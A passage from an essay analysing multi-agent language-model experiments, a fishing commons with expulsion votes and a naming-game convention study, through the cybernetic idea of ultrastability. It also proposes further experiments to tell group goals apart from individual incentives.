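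The agents often proposed the remedy, expulsion, but rarely passed it. Across all three versions, 17 per cent of proposals were laws that would visibly expel a named member, and 1.6 per cent of these passed. When the capacity fell to 56, 91 of 118 such proposals tried to expel two or more agents at once, and only one of the 91 passed. Rehm found that all seven groups whose first expulsion came in the first three rounds survived, compared with one of the six that waited six rounds or more. He treats this as suggestive, because healthier groups may also have acted earlier. Ashby's account also requires an early start.

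Rehm then let the agents reason for longer, which raised survival at a capacity of 56 from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Starting the group with 100 units of savings raised it by the same amount. The groups that reasoned for longer survived by expelling members, while almost all the surviving groups with savings kept all five members and shared the savings. When one agent could pass laws alone, survival was only 15 per cent.

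He also asked agents to vote on one law in different forms. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would come later. At the lowest capacity, agents approved their own expulsion in 91 per cent of votes when the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, and in 2.5 per cent when it included one about self-interest. Whether a group can change its rules in time therefore depends heavily on the voting system and the wording of the prompt, both of which the experimenter chose. Any ultrastability would be a property of the agents, the voting system and the prompt together.

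Most of Rehm's groups fail the test for ultrastability because their rule changes did not bring them back within limits. The few that survived might pass, but an observer would need to know whether they began changing laws when the stock fell and stopped when it recovered. Rehm reports the number of laws but does not report whether this happened.

### A convention and the minority that opposes it

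Agents in the naming game have no shared resource, but they can develop a shared habit. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose a name from a list of ten letters. If the two names matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. The agents remembered their last five encounters, and their prompts did not mention that they belonged to a population.

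Populations based on four different models all came to use a single name, three of them within about 15 rounds, and so did populations of 200 agents. The winning name was not always random. Given two names, agents without any memory picked each about equally often, but the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations ended up with the same one in all 40 runs. Ashery and colleagues call that name the strong convention and the other the weak one. The difference comes from how agents react to a mixed record of successes and failures.

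They then started populations in which everyone remembered only one name, and added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to change the whole population:

| Model | Agents in total | To overturn the strong name | To overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
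| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Below these numbers, most ordinary agents kept the old name. That might look like a population defending its convention, so it helps to work out what would happen without any defence. Suppose that ordinary agents simply use whichever name most of their last five partners used. Let c be the share of committed agents and q the probability that a random partner uses the new name. At least three of five partners use it with probability 10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵, so in a large, settled population

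q = c + (1 − c)(10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵).

With two committed agents in 24, this equation has a solution in which ordinary agents use the new name less than 1 per cent of the time. Once the committed fraction c passes about 0.165, the only solution is q = 1, where everyone uses the new name, so four committed agents in 24 would be just enough to switch the whole population. A population of pure imitators would therefore resist a small minority and give way to a larger one, as the real populations did, even though no imitator prefers either name.

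The real thresholds are sometimes much higher, but the difference between the two columns is evidence against a defence in most cases. A population that defended whatever convention it had would resist change in both directions. Llama 3.1 populations needed ten opponents to give up the strong name but abandoned the weak one with none. The individual agents' leanings explain this better than a group goal does. Claude populations resisted equally in both directions, but only about as much as imitators would. Llama 2 populations resisted strongly in both, which could be a defence or inertia, since agents that pay little attention to their partners would also be hard to convert.

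Ashery and colleagues describe conventions as steady states with basins of attraction, and the evidence supports this. A convention passes a test for negative feedback in the same weak sense as the market does, because agents that depart from it fail to match their partners and tend to return to it. It fails a test for directive correlation in which the size of the minority is the common cause, because ordinary agents do much the same whether they face one opponent or three. Each agent changes its choice after failures, but it does so in response to its own score.

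Changing the payoffs would separate the explanations more clearly. If the experimenter began to reward pairs for choosing different names, agents that only want points should drop the convention once all five encounters they remember took place after the change. If they kept using the same name and losing points, inertia and a group goal would both be possible explanations. Whether they also pressured agents that used other names would help to decide between the two, but in this game they could do that only if they were allowed to talk.

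Two experiments disturbed other kinds of agreement. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of agents whose conversations had become more and more alike received unrelated passages of text at intervals. They changed course briefly and then went back. This was a state disturbance, because the passages never entered the agents' stored memories. Nobody wanted the sameness, so the return to it is much like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), the experimenters added hostile agents to simulated societies that had been running for 10 or 20 rounds. Societies with similar levels of cooperation reacted differently, depending on whether their cooperation rested on shared expectations, on adapting to others' behaviour, or on choosing whom to deal with.

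### The missing experiment

Rehm's shrinking lake and the added agents are lasting changes, but they do not separate a group that protects a shared outcome from members who protect their own interests. For the lake, two changes together would do so. An experimenter would wait until a group had kept the stock at 100 for several months, then make one of these changes in separate copies of the group:

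| Change | Agents who want only income | Agents who also defend the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Fish multiply by 1.5 each month instead of 2 | Catch less | Catch less |
| Five new agents will take over the lake next month | Catch everything | Leave enough fish for the lake to recover |

Once growth slows, a full lake can supply only about 33 tons a month. If the group kept catching 50, the lake would hold 75 tons the next month, 37.5 the month after, and then none. Agents who understood this would cut back to protect their own income, so the experiment would show whether the group can adapt but not what it is protecting. Announcing a takeover removes the agents' personal reason to save fish. If they still left at least 50 tons, they would be protecting the lake for somebody else, which their prompts never asked them to do.

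None of these experiments reversed the effect of the agents' actions, the way the reversed screen does in the market. The guessing game could easily be changed to do this. After a group hit the hidden number, the experimenter would let it continue, but move the number and swap the messages "too high" and "too low". Agents that kept their old method would move further from the number each round, until everyone was guessing 0 or everyone was guessing 50. A group that could change its method might notice that the message "too high" is impossible when the sum is 0.
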